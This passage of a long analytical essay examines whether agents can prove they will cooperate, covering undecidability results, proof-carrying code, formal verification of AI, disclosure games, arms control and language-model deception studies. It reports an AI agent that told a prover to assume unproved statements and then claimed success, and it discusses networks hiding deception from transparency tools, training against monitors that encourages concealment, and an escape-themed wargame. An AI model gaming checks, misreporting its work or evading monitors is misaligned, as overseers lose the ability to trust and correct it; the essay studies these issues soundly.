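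The same difficulty applies to betrayal. For any program *M*, one can build a second program that runs *M* privately and takes the caps only if *M* stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program will take the caps could also tell whether *M* stops, which no checker can do. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, known as *Rice's theorem*, that no method can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

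Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem concerns what programs do, not how they are written. Rose can always find out whether Bill's program has fewer than 100 lines, or whether it contains an instruction to take a cap. If the program contains no such instruction and cannot add one, it will never take a cap. A question about what programs do may therefore be easy to answer for Bill's program, even if no method can answer it for every program.

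### Which promises evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle asks what a checker can achieve if it must support every verdict with evidence that a machine can verify in finite time. The checker may read the program and run it for any length of time.

If the rule is "never take the caps", the checker can confirm any violation by running the program until the violation happens, but it cannot confirm compliance in general. A program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may take the caps on the next one. A method that could certify every harmless program would also identify every program *M* that never stops. Since running programs identifies the ones that do stop, the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

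More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a fact about a program's visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour establishes the fact regardless of what the program does later. The table applies this to promises Bill might make.

| Promise | Can evidence always confirm a breach? | Can evidence always confirm compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never takes the caps | Yes | No |
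| Hands over the cap in reply to this message | No | Yes |
| Eventually answers every message | No | No |
| Publishes the same thing whatever Rose's secret is | No | No |
| Any of these within a fixed number of steps, for a fixed set of messages | Yes | Yes |

The secrecy promise is hard to check because Rose has to compare two runs of the program, one for each possible secret. If one run has published a number and the other hasn't, the silence may reveal the secret, or the second run may just be slower.

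Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require visible actions from a program, such as signing a statement before it acts. Rose can follow this advice for the first half of the bargain by sending the message to her copy of Bill's program and watching for the cap. But she also wants to keep the cap afterwards, and that part of the promise prohibits an action instead of requiring one.

A checker that never certifies a harmful program must also fail to certify some harmless ones. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own harmlessness and takes the caps if it finds one. A reliable checker can never issue that certificate, because the program would find it and take the caps. The program therefore searches forever and harms nobody. It is not much longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was under 950 characters longer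 than its checker.

### Time limits and safe lists

Most deals don't last forever. If Rose only needs to know whether Bill's program will take the caps within the next hour, she can find out by running a copy for an hour's worth of steps. All of Pérez-Acle's rules can be checked this way if they have a time limit.

A checker that correctly predicts what every program will do within a time limit must, for some programs, take nearly as long as the limit. Suppose Rose's checker always answers in half the limit. Bill can submit a program that runs her checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts before time runs out. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The only checker that was ever right ran the program for the full limit, and one that ran it for half the limit was wrong every time.

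This may be acceptable for a deal lasting an hour, but for a deal lasting a year, Rose would need a year of computing before she could agree, or almost four days on a machine a hundred times faster than Bill's. She would also need to know in advance which messages the program will receive that year.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle their programs can always be checked. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in only 2*ᵐ* different states, so if it hasn't misbehaved after that many steps, it is repeating itself and will never misbehave. But running that many steps for a program with just 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right about programs of a given memory size needs at least nearly that much memory itself. If Bill and Rose have equal amounts of memory, neither could check every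 program the other might be without using almost all of its own.

A checker can do much better if it doesn't have to judge every program. Suppose it must admit some programs, must refuse others, and may treat the rest either way. It then needs only a list that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse, and a way to tell whether a program is on the list. For example, Rose could agree to deal with anyone whose program has just two instructions, one to release the cap and one to stop. She can recognise these programs at a glance and may refuse all others.

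Such lists are already in use. The eBPF verifier, a component of the Linux operating system, admits extensions to the system's core only if it can prove them safe. A simple list can exclude many harmless programs, though. Pérez-Acle checked every possible machine of a very small kind against the rule "no forbidden instruction anywhere". The rule never admitted a harmful machine, but it admitted only 72 percent of the harmless ones with three states and 47 percent of those with five.

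### Random programs and hostile ones

To see how often these limits matter for ordinary code, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent ever performed the forbidden operation, usually within the first six steps. The next table shows how many of these harmful programs passed a test that ran them for a fixed number of steps.

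| Length of the test | Harmful 24-instruction programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

The 64-step test missed two programs in the collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. No harmful program of 4 instructions passed the 8-step test, so longer programs need longer tests.

Tests of secrecy wrongly rejected some programs that kept the secret, up to 0.37 percent of them, no matter how long the tests ran. In the longest tests, every mistake that Pérez-Acle examined involved a program that published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so the two records did not match when the test stopped.

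Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidents but less so about deception, because a mimic has every reason to choose a program that passes the test. The Goldbach program passed tests of up to a million steps. A similar program that waited for a square number of at least one million was caught at step 1,001, but its author could have picked a larger number.

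### Letting honest agents do the work

The main reply is that Rose doesn't have to understand every program Bill could have written. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, stress that Rice's theorem is about *arbitrary* programs. A designer can start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, to build an unlimited number of programs that all have it. An honest agent that wants others to trust it can restrict itself to programs of that kind.

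It can also supply the proof. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), designed a system for a computer that receives programs from strangers.

1. The receiver publishes a precise statement of what it considers safe.
2. The sender writes a program and a proof that the program meets that statement, and sends both.
3. The receiver runs a short, simple checking program over the proof. If the proof is valid, the receiver runs the program as often as it likes without watching it.

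Finding a proof may be very hard, but that is the job of the sender, who knows why the program was written as it was. Checking the proof is quick, and the receiver needs no signature or trusted third party. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, the check normally fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

A valid proof of cooperation is an index, like the scratch mark high on the tree, because Bill cannot prove that his program will hand over the cap if it won't. Rose can therefore refuse anyone who doesn't supply a proof, much as DUPOC does. Bill's Goldbach program is then no longer a problem for her, because he can't prove that it will cooperate without first settling the conjecture.

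The limits that Pérez-Acle proved still apply, but they now affect honest agents whose programs are hard to certify. In the cap game, an honest agent gains 2 from being trusted, so it benefits from putting its program into a provable form if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 2. If the loss would be greater, it stays away, as the deceivers do, and Rose misses a swap that would have benefited both.

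### What a certifiable form costs

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers proved correct. seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and its proofs have about 165,000. When the team later added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year. An agent that often revised itself could not have kept such proofs up to date.

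AI has reduced the labour of writing proofs about programs. Donaldson saw models suddenly become much better at writing proofs in late 2025. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software together with its proofs, and an automatic prover confirmed all 49,280 statements that the software had to satisfy. For one encryption program, a person spent about six hours supervising the agents, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. That is only one comparison, and most of the proofs showed only that the programs would not crash or misuse memory, not that they computed the right results. Even so, the labour of proof will probably be a much smaller obstacle for advanced agents than it has been for people.

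The greater drawback of requiring proof may be that it limits what an agent can do. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an agent which must prove each action safe before taking it will have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The paper also concludes that only narrow AI, a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, can have a lasting safety certificate. It proves that no method can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification.

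This conclusion seems too strong, for the reason Melo and colleagues give. An agent can limit itself to modifications that come with a proof that the property survives. It will miss some improvements, perhaps valuable ones, but it can keep changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting an agent's modifications avoids the theorem, so the disagreement is about how much such an agent would lose, which no theorem establishes.

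Bill could also take an easier approach and certify only a small part of his agent. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks each output of an AI system and replaces any that breaks the rules with a harmless one. The system inside can be as complicated as Bill likes, provided that it always finishes computing its answer. To show that he will keep a promise about the cap, he needs to prove only that the filter controls the cap and that the filter is correct. This works when the filter can detect a breach from a single output, but it would miss a plan that does harm through many outputs that each look innocent.

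Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a safe and trusted system will fail to solve some problems that people can solve. They call a system *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. One example is a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will stop, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops otherwise. A safe system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. Anyone who trusts the system can therefore conclude that the program stops.

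The result is sound, but it seems to rule out little. The unsolvable problem refers to the system itself, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that looser definitions of safety and trust may be good enough in practice. Agents that read each other's code will encounter programs that refer to them more often than most software does. But self-reference can also help these agents, since two DUPOCs rely on it to prove that they will cooperate.

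### Whether "will cooperate" can be stated precisely

A proof establishes only the statement it proves, so a program can pass every proof and still be wrong. In Philipp's project, an AI agent wrote a program for secure connections and swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had asked for a proof that the formula was right. The mistake was discovered when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independently written program of the same kind, and the message was decrypted incorrectly. In an encryption program, the agent hard-coded a number that was right only for the smallest of several settings, and again every proof succeeded.

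Those were honest mistakes, but an agent can also weaken the question on purpose. Early in the project, the agent failed to prove some statements, told the prover to assume them, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. Rose should therefore write the statement herself, as the receiver does in Necula's system, and reject any proof that relies on assumptions she hasn't accepted.

In the cap game, "will cooperate" is easy to define if a locked box holds both caps and only Bill's and Rose's programs control it. It means that Bill's program outputs "release" when it receives a certain message, a condition Rose can write in one line.

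Proving from an agent's program that it will cooperate is much harder when cooperation means treating a partner fairly for ten years, or doing nothing to harm her business. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. The engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had proofs that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but they had no proof that it would land. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission.

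Dickson was criticising two proposals in particular. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that building advanced AI to provably meet human requirements will soon be feasible and is the only way to guarantee control over it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a model of the world, a statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both.

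*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that safety guarantees hold only relative to a model of the world. But the model can give cautious bounds instead of exact predictions. For example, it is enough to establish correctly that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting that it will reach 43. The paper adds that a guarantee can limit a probability, or cover a short period after which the system must stop or pass a new check. According to the paper, such guarantees should help parties who don't trust each other, because each can check them independently.

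Rose could use the same approach by requiring that Bill's program send messages to only two addresses, since she can't list everything that would harm her business. This rule prevents many harms she hasn't thought of, but it also forbids many harmless actions, so the program again loses some capability. Critics of such guarantees have also pointed out that a message to a permitted address could still contain a hidden instruction.

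"Will cooperate" is provable when the deal consists of a few actions by a machine that both sides understand. The more a deal depends on the outside world, the less closely the provable statement matches what the parties care about, and a deceiver can look for ways to harm its partner without making the statement false.

### Programs that nobody wrote

So far Bill has been able to choose how to write his program, but the developer of a neural network has much less choice. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the network performs well, and the result contains no line that reads "if this happens, take the caps". Rose can read every weight and calculate exactly what the network will output for any message she thinks of. But she cannot read the rule it follows directly from the weights, and its developer may not know the rule either.

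An ordinary network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and always finishes, as Melo and colleagues point out, so the halting problem does not explain the difficulty here. Rose could in principle try every input, but an input of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. If Bill runs the network in a loop, feeding its outputs back in as inputs, it may never finish.

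Better methods help only to a limited extent. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) surveys results on how hard it is to verify networks. No known method is fast in every case, even for simple properties of a common type of network. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) examines a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind large language models, and finds that in the worst case verification needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Existing tools can verify some simpler networks in practice, but transformers "remain largely out of reach".

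Großmann notes that these are worst cases too. But the earlier reply to worst cases works less well here, because a developer who trains a system can't simply avoid tangled code as an honest programmer can. Even an honest developer gets whatever training produces and may have no proof to offer. Cryptographic results also show that some hidden behaviour can be infeasible for any realistic inspector to detect.

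Rose's remaining option is to use *transparency tools*, methods that turn a network's weights into a description that people or other programs can follow. A useful description has to be much shorter than the network, so the tool must leave things out. It might omit that the network treats messages sent after dark a little differently, because nothing suggests that this matters. If the real deal takes place at night, Rose would miss the detail she needed. An agent that knows how the tool works could hide its betrayal in the kind of detail that the tool omits.

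### Inspecting the training instead of the finished agent

Some AI safety researchers accept that inspecting a finished deceiver is close to hopeless, and conclude that inspection should start earlier. A network doesn't begin training with a plan to fool anyone, so developers who apply transparency tools throughout training can catch the first signs of deception before the network is able to hide them, and steer training away from it. The tools only have to work on the networks that this particular training run passes through, rather than on every possible network. A network also has no reason to deceive its trainers until it cares about what happens after its current task, so it may be enough for the tools to detect that concern instead of deception itself.

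How much early inspection helps depends on how gradually deception develops. Suppose each check with a tool has a 30 percent chance of detecting the early signs, and that misses are independent. If developers run ten checks before the network learns to hide, the chance that all of them miss is about 3 percent. If they run only two, it is 49 percent. If the network becomes a capable deceiver between one check and the next, the early inspections will not catch it.

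Another objection is that using a tool to guide training changes what the tool measures. If training penalises whatever the tool detects, it favours both honest networks and networks whose deception the tool can't detect. This can happen without the network intending it. Großmann cites research in which training AI models against a monitor of their written reasoning encouraged them to conceal misbehaviour. Developers can reduce this selection by using the tool only to decide when to abandon a training run and start again, but some remains. If half of all runs would produce a deceptive network and the tool catches nine in ten of those, about one in eleven of the networks that pass will be deceptive.

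A further criticism is that if a tool is less capable than the network, the network may learn to exploit what the tool leaves out, however clever the person reading its reports is. A tool capable enough to prevent this could classify the network as deceptive or not, making the reports unnecessary. On this view, developers should train a detector directly on the network's weights and let it learn which patterns indicate deception. But they would need many examples of deceptive networks, and the detector would have to recognise deceivers unlike any of these. Nobody has explained convincingly where the examples would come from. The critic also allowed that watching the training would make a detector's verdict much safer, so developers could use both methods.

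Even if early inspection works well, it mainly benefits the developer, who is present from the start. Rose meets Bill's agent after its training is over. To gain the same assurance, she would need a record of the whole training run, evidence that the record is genuine, and evidence that the network in front of her is the one that run produced. Two agents that build a successor together can get this assurance because both can inspect the successor from the first step. If nobody kept a record of the training of Bill's agent, Rose can inspect only the finished weights.

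## Why agents that could disclose may refuse

Suppose Bill kept full records of his agent's training and could give Rose convincing evidence of how often it keeps its promises. Economists have an argument that he will show her the evidence, even if the results are mediocre, because she will think worse of him if he stays silent.

### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) developed the argument for markets in which sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Milgrom's salesman can report or withhold each piece of data about a product, but he can't misreport it, perhaps because the law punishes false advertising. This is *verifiable disclosure*, in which the receiver can check the information and the sender can't fake it. If disclosure costs nothing and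 the buyer notices when the salesman withholds something, the buyer assumes that the missing information is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Suppose three kinds of agent are equally common, and they keep their promises with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Each can prove its probability without giving anything up. Others offer an agent a payoff equal to the share of promises they expect it to keep, so an agent they expect to keep 60 percent gets 0.6.

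1. If nobody discloses, every agent gets the average, 0.6. The 0.9 agents can get 0.9 by disclosing, so they do.
2. The silent agents are now a mix of 0.6 and 0.3, with an average of 0.45. The 0.6 agents do better by disclosing.
3. Only the 0.3 agents are still silent. Observers can work this out and offer them 0.3, which is also what they would get by disclosing.

This process is called *unravelling*. At the end of it, observers know every agent's reliability, including that of the agents who said nothing.

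Now suppose that proving its figure lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2, perhaps because it has to rewrite its program in a form that others can certify. The 0.9 agents still disclose, since they keep 0.7. A 0.6 agent would keep only 0.4, which is less than the 0.45 it gets by staying silent alongside the 0.3 agents. The 0.6 and 0.3 agents therefore both stay silent, and Rose can't tell them apart.

The same cost allows a second stable outcome. If observers assume that any silent agent is a 0.3, a 0.6 agent gets 0.3 by staying silent and 0.4 by disclosing, so it discloses and the assumption is correct. In this example, the 0.6 agents always disclose if the cost is below 0.15 and never do if it is above 0.3. In between, their choice depends on what observers expect. When observers assume that silent agents are 0.3s, Rose is better informed, but both the 0.6 and the 0.3 agents get less than in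 the first outcome.

### Other ways the argument fails

Unravelling also requires observers to know that a silent agent could have disclosed. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the agents of each kind can't prove anything, like the owner of a neural network who kept no training records. The 0.9 and 0.6 agents that can disclose do so. The silent agents are the other half of those two groups and all of the 0.3 agents, with an average of 0.525. A 0.3 agent that could disclose gains by hiding among agents that can't, while a 0.9 agent without proof gets far less than it deserves. If only one agent in ten lacked proof, the silent average would be 0.375.

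*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reviews several explanations for why companies disclose less than the theory predicts. One is that sellers avoid collecting data about their own quality so that nobody can later demand it. Bill could delete his training records for the same reason, leaving himself unable to disclose them. Another explanation is that a seller with good news today may keep quiet because disclosing it would make silence harder to explain when the news is bad. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) adds uncertainty about what the audience prefers. For example, an agent that forgives mistakes may not disclose this if it doesn't know whether Rose wants a lenient partner or a strict one.

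Jin and colleagues removed these complications in a laboratory game and found that unravelling still failed. A sender saw a number and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Participants played 45 rounds, switching roles and partners at random. Receivers consistently guessed too high when they saw nothing, so senders with middling numbers had little reason to reveal them. Telling receivers the average of the disclosed numbers didn't help. When receivers learned how often senders had disclosed each number, their guesses improved and senders disclosed more.

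### Information that an opponent can use

In all these examples, an agent with good news wants others to know it. But others can also use what an agent discloses to take advantage of it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders who would rather keep the receiver uninformed, such as a contractor whose client would use full information to push the price down to the lowest the contractor would accept. Many outcomes are then possible, and in some the sender is worse off than if it had never been able to prove anything.

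*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which the danger is military. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if Country 2 rejects the offer. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and Country 2 would win 30 percent of the time if weak and 70 percent if strong. Country 2 then expects 20 from a war if weak and 60 if strong, and will accept any offer at least that large.

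If Country 2 is equally likely to be weak or strong, Country 1 does best to offer 20. Half the time Country 2 is weak and accepts, leaving Country 1 with 80. Otherwise they fight and Country 1 expects 20, for an average of 50. An offer of 60 would prevent war but leave Country 1 with only 40.

A strong Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is the weak point in its defences. If Country 1 attacked there, it would gain 10 and Country 2 would lose 30. Country 1 won't attack either place without an inspection, because it would lose 20 if it chose the wrong one. A strong Country 2 that admitted inspectors would get its 60 and then lose 30 to the attack, so it prefers to fight. Weak and strong countries both refuse inspection, so Country 1 learns nothing from the refusal.

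If Country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would lose nothing by doing so. But AI agents may be unable to disclose so selectively, as DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022). An agent that can prove its intentions only by sharing its source code, or all the weights of a network without cleanly separated parts, may also reveal its vulnerabilities.

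### Disclosure in exchange for a commitment

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose *conditional disclosure*, in which an agent reveals information only to others that have committed not to exploit it. Country 2 could admit inspectors if Country 1 is bound to offer 70 to a strong opponent and not to exploit the weak point. A strong Country 2 then gets 70 instead of 60, and Country 1 keeps 30 instead of the 20 it would expect from war. The inspection is still necessary, because a weak Country 2 would also claim to be strong if the claim alone were enough to get 70.

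The general model adds disclosure to Tennenholtz's program game. Programs that match the agreed set share their private information and carry out the plan. If one player submits something else, the others punish it and withhold their private information from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, as in Tennenholtz's game, any achievable outcome that every player prefers to being punished can be an equilibrium. Some of these outcomes are efficient, meaning no player could do better without another doing worse.

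The proof relies on several strong assumptions:

- Players can prove their private information and cannot prove anything false.
- Each program can read the others before it discloses anything, and it really is the program that acts for its owner.
- A commitment still binds after the other side has handed over its information.
- Players can keep their information from a deviator, since the punishment may work only if the deviator is uncertain.
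- Players share a trusted source of random numbers and agree beforehand on how likely each kind of private information is.

Even then, the theorem shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and the players could settle on a worse one. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the model as an ideal standard that no current human institution or AI system meets.

They also replace the exact matching with a version of Oesterheld's simulation method. If the programs disclose and cooperate unconditionally 1 percent of the time, a player who deviates gains at most about 2 percent of the game's highest payoff.

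An agent that lets others read its program may reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other in full and report only the agreed actions and disclosures, and if one tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. Both sides would then have to trust the box. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton share the second worry, since AI systems from different developers may not understand one another's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

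### Why capable agents might still stay opaque

Clifton and colleagues conclude that if agents don't disclose even conditionally, they must be unable to. This follows only if agents reach an efficient equilibrium whenever one is available, which the researchers admit is not guaranteed. They give three reasons why very capable AI agents might not disclose even when they can.

The first reason is competitive pressure. An opaque agent may be able to redesign itself, or build a successor, so that others can read it. But if this is slow and difficult, a rival could use the time to gain a decisive lead. The choice to become transparent may then be a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the lead is worth more than the cooperation that transparency would bring, each agent does better to stay opaque and pursue the lead, whatever the other does, and neither can yet read the other well enough to make its choice depend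 on the other's. Clifton and colleagues find this most plausible early in a period when several AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable.

Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors, examine an opponent's inner workings or foresee how their own reasoning could lead to a fight. At that stage, they might be little better than people at proving what they intend.

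The third reason is computational and could apply to agents at any level of ability. A complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that no short description captures it. An outsider could learn it only by running computationally intensive simulations of what the civilisation would do in different situations, and might still be unable to confirm that it had simulated the real civilisation.

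These reasons are speculative, since nobody has observed such agents. The first two would matter most for a limited time, but a war during that time could determine which agents survive to become transparent later. Clifton and colleagues also warn that modest improvements could make conflict worse. For example, agents that can make their commitments more credible may make more threats and end up carrying some of them out.

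### Arms control

Governments have faced a similar choice for a century. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why countries seldom agree to limit their weapons when an agreement would save both sides money. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. But a country could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, so Coe and Vaynman ask why it doesn't.

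In their model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. Inspections must detect cheating often enough to deter it, and they must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather attack or build up its own forces. Suppose inspectors must catch cheating at least 60 percent of the time to deter it, but access that lets them catch it more than 40 percent of the time also exposes the inspected country to attack. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. If a better inspection method raised the 40 percent limit to 70 percent, any detection rate from 60 to 70 percent would work. The model predicts that when inspections reveal nothing useful in a war, the two sides can always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat.

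Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over the past two centuries.

**Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether meeting inspectors' demands would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

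Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without needing inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily count them. The powers failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be put to military use. France wanted inspections of these forces, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

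The 1987 Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because satellites couldn't reliably track mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The later proposal gave inspectors access to one production site, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

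The warships are the most persuasive evidence, because the same governments in the same years made agreements only where they did not need inspections. The missile treaty is less clear evidence. Soviet leaders decided that inspections were safe after concluding that their military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence, but they may have reached that conclusion more readily because they already wanted an agreement. Coe and Vaynman also say that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections that posed no danger to the regime. That seems too strong, because they report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which is a good reason to avoid permanent inspectors.

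The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues instead that arms control fails because hostile governments won't give up weapons they consider essential to their aims. It adds that Washington often goes on honouring agreements long after its opponents have broken them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a hostile country will comply if the other side would catch it and respond. But NIPP's second point challenges the model directly, because detection deters nobody if no response follows. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty created by political change within a country can also make agreements possible. The danger of inspections is therefore probably one important obstacle among several.

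Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a country and report only whether it was complying. This would serve the same purpose as DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box and have the same weakness, because the third party could be compromised, as when the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

### What to infer from a refusal

If honest agents never had a reason to refuse, Rose could treat every refusal as an admission of deception. The more often honest agents have a reason, the less she should infer from a refusal. Suppose deceivers always refuse, because they have no honest evidence to show. The table then gives the chance that an agent who refuses is honest.

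| Honest agents that refuse | If half of all agents are honest | If four in five are honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% | 29% |
| 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| All | 50% | 80% |

With the cap game's payoffs, Rose should trust an agent that is more likely than not to be honest. If four in five agents are honest and more than a quarter of those have good reasons to refuse, she does better trusting an agent that has refused than turning it away. But if she does so regularly, deceivers may become more common, until a refusal is again a good reason not to deal.

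People can infer too little or too much from a refusal to disclose. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were too trusting, since senders had no innocent reason to hide a high number. American officials made the opposite mistake about Iraq. They overlooked a reason for withholding information that had nothing to do with weapons, although some intelligence analysts had pointed it out at the time.

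Rose can learn more by looking at what an agent refuses. An agent that is only protecting a vulnerability should accept a check that keeps the vulnerability hidden, as both superpowers accepted the missile sensor. If it refuses that check too, she has much better grounds for suspicion. This approach didn't help in Iraq, because the sites where inspections most threatened Saddam were also good places to hide weapons, and nobody could check them for weapons without exposing his vulnerabilities.

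## Language models as deceivers and as detectors

Large language models can act as either deceivers or detectors. Researchers can have one model try to mislead another, run the game hundreds of times, and repeat it with more capable models to see whether deception or detection improves more, which they can't do with cuckoos or students.

### Which role improves faster

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) was an early test of deception and detection by language models. It used a game in which one player secretly kills the others, while the survivors discuss each murder and vote to banish a suspect. More advanced models did better as the killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because they argued more persuasively. But they may also have been better at finding the killer.

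*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) rates language models as both deceivers and detectors. Its game has five crewmates and two impostors. The impostors win if they kill enough crewmates to make the two sides equal in number, or if time runs out. The crewmates win by voting out both impostors or by finishing their tasks. The models received the rules but no advice to lie.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games out of eleven. Over 810 games with 11 models, each model received one rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were far better impostors than the rest, but smaller models were about as good at being crewmates. In 400 more games between Llama 3.3 and the much smaller Phi-4, Llama 3.3 was the better impostor and Phi-4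 was the better crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that progress in AI was making models better at deceiving but not at detecting deception.

The crewmate rating is a weak measure of detection, though. In the 810 games, each model played one of five crewmates on a mixed team, so even an excellent detector had only one vote. Crewmates can also win without detecting anyone, by finishing their tasks. In the 400 games, all the crewmates were the same model, which avoided the single-vote problem, but those games covered only two models.

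In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly models' skill as deceivers and as detectors rises with their general ability. They tested the models in four games and based general ability on how people rank the models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena.

| Game | What the deceiver does | Deceiver's skill as ability rises | Detector's skill as ability rises | Success against a deceiver 400 points ahead |
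|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues a case before a judge | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a program | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape its developer | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

Detection improved faster than deception in three of the four games. The apparent exception was Backdoor Code, where smarter models were better at writing flaws that worked, but those flaws were no harder to spot.

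Mafia and *Among Us* gave opposite results, which is surprising because the games are similar. The make-up of the teams may explain the difference. Engels and colleagues matched one deceiver model against one detector model, so better detection could affect the result more than in a mixed team.

The last column of the table, which is less encouraging, gives the chance that oversight succeeds when the deceiver's general ability is 400 points above the first detector's, even if the detector can work through a chain of intermediate models. Detection can improve faster than deception as general ability rises and still lose. Suppose the two sides start level, and that 400 points of general ability add 400 to a detector's rating in the game but only 200 to a deceiver's. If both sides gain 400 points of ability, the detector wins 76 percent of the time. If only the deceiver gains them, the detector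 wins 24 percent of the time. Faster improvement helps detectors only if they keep up with deceivers, and people probably won't, because they don't get better at spotting lies with practice.

Later work has not settled which role improves faster. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models in several games with hidden roles and found that some were better at deceiving and others at detecting, even in the same game. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of *Among Us* and found that impostors mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and that this rarely helped them win.

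### Frontier models with a secret

A model can be good at deceiving but seldom do it. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested how often eight recent models deceive when nobody tells them to. Four agents talk and then each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. One agent learns which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information.

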